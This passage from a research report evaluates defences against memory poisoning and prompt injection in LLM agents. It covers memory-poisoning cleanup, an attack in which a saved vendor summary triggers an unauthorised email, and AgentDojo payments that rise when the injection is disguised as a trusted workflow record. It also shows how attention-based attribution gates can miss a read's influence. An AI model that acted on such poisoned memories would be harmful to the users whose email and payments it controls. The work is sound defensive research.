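A cleanup succeeded if the agent removed or neutralised the bad rule and kept every benign memory that the case required. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the rule in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but in 30.2% of cases they also lost at least one required memory, so only 56.1% of cleanups succeeded. In another 6.4%, they kept the benign memories but left the rule in place.

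| Model | Harness | Native | Mem0 | Mem0-Graph | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 46% | 35% | 39% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes | 37% | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw | 70% | 65% | 56% | 89% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Hermes | 47% | 60% | 55% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 88% | 86% | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hermes | 51% | 62% | 35% | 24% |

The 30.2 points resemble the damage from deleting everything in an imprecise blast radius, but they don't measure precision, because a case fails if the agent loses even one of many memories. The agent may also have identified the bad rule correctly and then lost something else while rewriting its memory.

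The harness made more difference than the model. With A-MEM, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 93% of cases under OpenClaw and 24% under Hermes, a gap of 69 points. The largest gap between two models in the same setup was 51 points. The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. GPT-5.5 did best with every memory system under OpenClaw, but MiniMax-M3 did best under Hermes with Mem0-Graph and A-MEM. An operator who compared the models under only one harness could pick the wrong model for another.

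### Hosted runs of MemLineage and Airlock

Ouyang and Hou also ran their two-session attack on three hosted models. In this attack, a saved summary of a vendor's document can lead to an unauthorised email.

| Model | Emails sent without a defence | Emails sent with MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 5 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |
| gpt-5.2 | 0 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |

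All three models come from OpenAI. The researchers also tried to run a Claude model, but their subscription didn't offer it. Even the differences among these three could be due to chance. If every model had sent the email at the pooled rate of 7 in 40, about one in seven sets of ten runs would contain no emails.

These runs also provide little information about attribution because they used the Coarse rule, which treats every writer alike. The zeros in the last column are consistent with a gate that works for any model, but they don't show whether any model relied on the vendor's document.

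A second test shows how much a writer's reliance on a read can vary even within the same model. On six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through tool results, an undefended gpt-5.3-codex made the attacker's payment in 1 of 6. Ouyang and Hou then set up the agent to trust workflow records in tool results and made the attack look like such a record. The agent made the payment in all 6. A comparison of model families therefore has to keep the instructions and the format of the reads the same.

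Zhan and colleagues covered more families in their 161 smart-home runs. They used Qwen 3.8 27B in 86 runs and divided the other 75 among Gemma 4 31B, GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4, Opus 5.5, and a mixture in which Opus planned and Qwen agents carried out the plan. In every run with a fault, including all 80 on Qwen, the model that read the corrupted booking adopted it. Without containment, the Qwen agents issued 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, and Gemma and the three commercial models issued 75 in 20 runs. With either version of Airlock, none got through on any model.

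Every model always adopted the booking, so the experiment could not reveal a difference in adoption. The calendar was probably the agents' only source for bookings, so even a cautious model had little reason to doubt it. The five deployments other than Qwen also had only about 15 runs each, and a model that ignored the booking one time in ten would still adopt it in all 15 runs about a fifth of the time.

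The assistant's answers don't show a difference between the models either. Counting every delivery had a precision of roughly 1/6 with each model, but only one question concerned the corrupted room, so a difference had little chance to appear. Writers probably differ most when a read is one of several considerations. In the passive-exposure experiments, for example, the same negative report shifted GPT-5.6 Sol's choices by 49 points and Gemma 4 E4B's by 0.

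### The heads that carry an earlier answer

Scores based on attention have a further difficulty, because models differ in which of their attention heads carry a read's influence. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this in 22 open models using a very simple read, the model's own previous answer. The model sees a question such as "Is chess a sport?", a one-word answer inserted as its own, and then a second question about chess. If $\ell$ is the log-odds that it answers yes to the second question, the effect of the first answer is

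$$\kappa = \ell(\text{first answer Yes}) - \ell(\text{first answer No}).$$

The two versions differ in a single token, so comparing them is a clean test of influence by replacement. Armstrong then ranked each model's attention heads by how much they contributed to the effect and, using different subjects, copied the outputs of the top ten heads from the "Yes" version into the "No" version. A share of 1 means that the copied outputs reproduced the full effect, and a share above 1 means that the other heads push the opposite way.

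| Model | Share carried by ten heads |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 1.24 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 |

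Among tuned models of similar size, the share is 0.79 for Llama but 0.41 for Qwen2.5. The gap between the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B is even larger, so two models from one family can differ more than two models from different families. The depth at which the effect occurs does seem to depend on family. In the Qwen models, later tokens start to pick up the first answer 35% to 65% of the way through the layers, compared with 15% to 30% in Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

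Armstrong ranked heads by their effect on the output, not by their attention weights, and a one-word answer is much simpler than a retrieved document. Still, the results suggest that an attention score needs to be fitted separately for each model. A score that uses only ten heads might capture nearly all of a read's influence in a small model and about a quarter in a large one. Averaging over all heads can hide influence that only a few heads carry. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so if ten of them carried the influence and gave the read all their attention, they would raise the average by less than 0.01. A gate with a threshold of 0.10 would probably drop the edge.

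Sightline fits its weights to each model and keeps the heads separate, which should help, but the system prompt may also matter. When Armstrong replaced a prompt about answering a survey with one for a helpful assistant, mostly the same heads carried the effect in five of six models. In the sixth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the ten heads chosen under the survey prompt carried −0.70 of the effect, so they pushed the answer the other way. An operator who rewrites an agent's system prompt should therefore recheck the gate even if the model hasn't changed.

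The trace that the first answer left in the model's internal state was more consistent across models. In each model, Armstrong found one direction in that state whose removal left at most 17% of the effect. A score based on such a direction might need less adjustment than one based on heads, but it would still have to be fitted to each model and tested on ordinary reads.

### Moving a threshold to another model

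Scoring a read by removing it avoids the problem of choosing heads, but the scores can also differ in scale between models. Suppose that removing the note about Corvin lowers the log-probability of the Friday promise by 4 in each of two models, but the first splits the sentence into 8 tokens and the second into 12. The log-probability then falls by 0.50 per token in the first and 0.33 in the second, so a threshold of 0.40 keeps the edge only for the first. Judge models have no common scale either, so one judge's 0.3 may not be equivalent to another's.

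A modest shift in scores between models can make a calibrated threshold miss many more true parents. If the scores of true parents in model A follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a threshold of 0.37 misses about 1% of them. If model B has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.50, that threshold misses about 10%. Sightline's guarantee wouldn't cover this, because it requires new cases to resemble the calibration data. Sightline reports results for four models, but each was calibrated separately, so the results don't show whether a threshold set on one model works on another.

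### A crossed experiment

An experiment could separate the writer effect from the judge effect and test the thresholds at the same time:

1. Record a few hundred contexts from working agents and give every writer exactly the same ones, with the same system prompt and tools. This removes the differences in storage and retrieval that affect the MemSecBench rates.
2. Include at least two sizes from each family, so that a difference in size doesn't pass for a difference in family.
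3. Sample each writer repeatedly with the suspect read, without it, and with a corrected version. This establishes the true dependents for each writer separately.
4. Show every write to every judge without naming the writer, including writes from the judge's own family.
5. Set the threshold on half of the contexts with one writer, then test it on the other half with every writer.

The third step uses nearly all the compute. Running each writer 20 times with the suspect read and 20 times without it takes 32,000 generations for four writers and 200 contexts with one suspect read each. If the writes vary as much as in the earlier example of choosing a mill, this measures each writer's average reliance on the suspect reads with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The standard error for a single edge is about 15 points, which is too large to label most edges. Reducing it to 5 points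 takes 288,000 generations, and testing corrected reads adds half as many again. By comparison, having four judges assess one write per writer and context takes 3,200 calls.

Fixed contexts limit the experiment to single edges. Measuring how differences accumulate over a chain would also require each writer to work from its own earlier writes, as the agents in MemSecBench did.

The results should include the miss rate and the false-positive rate as well as precision. In the example at the start, judge A had the same error rates for both writers, so its threshold transferred without adjustment. Its precision still fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and someone who looked only at precision would have recalibrated the gate unnecessarily.
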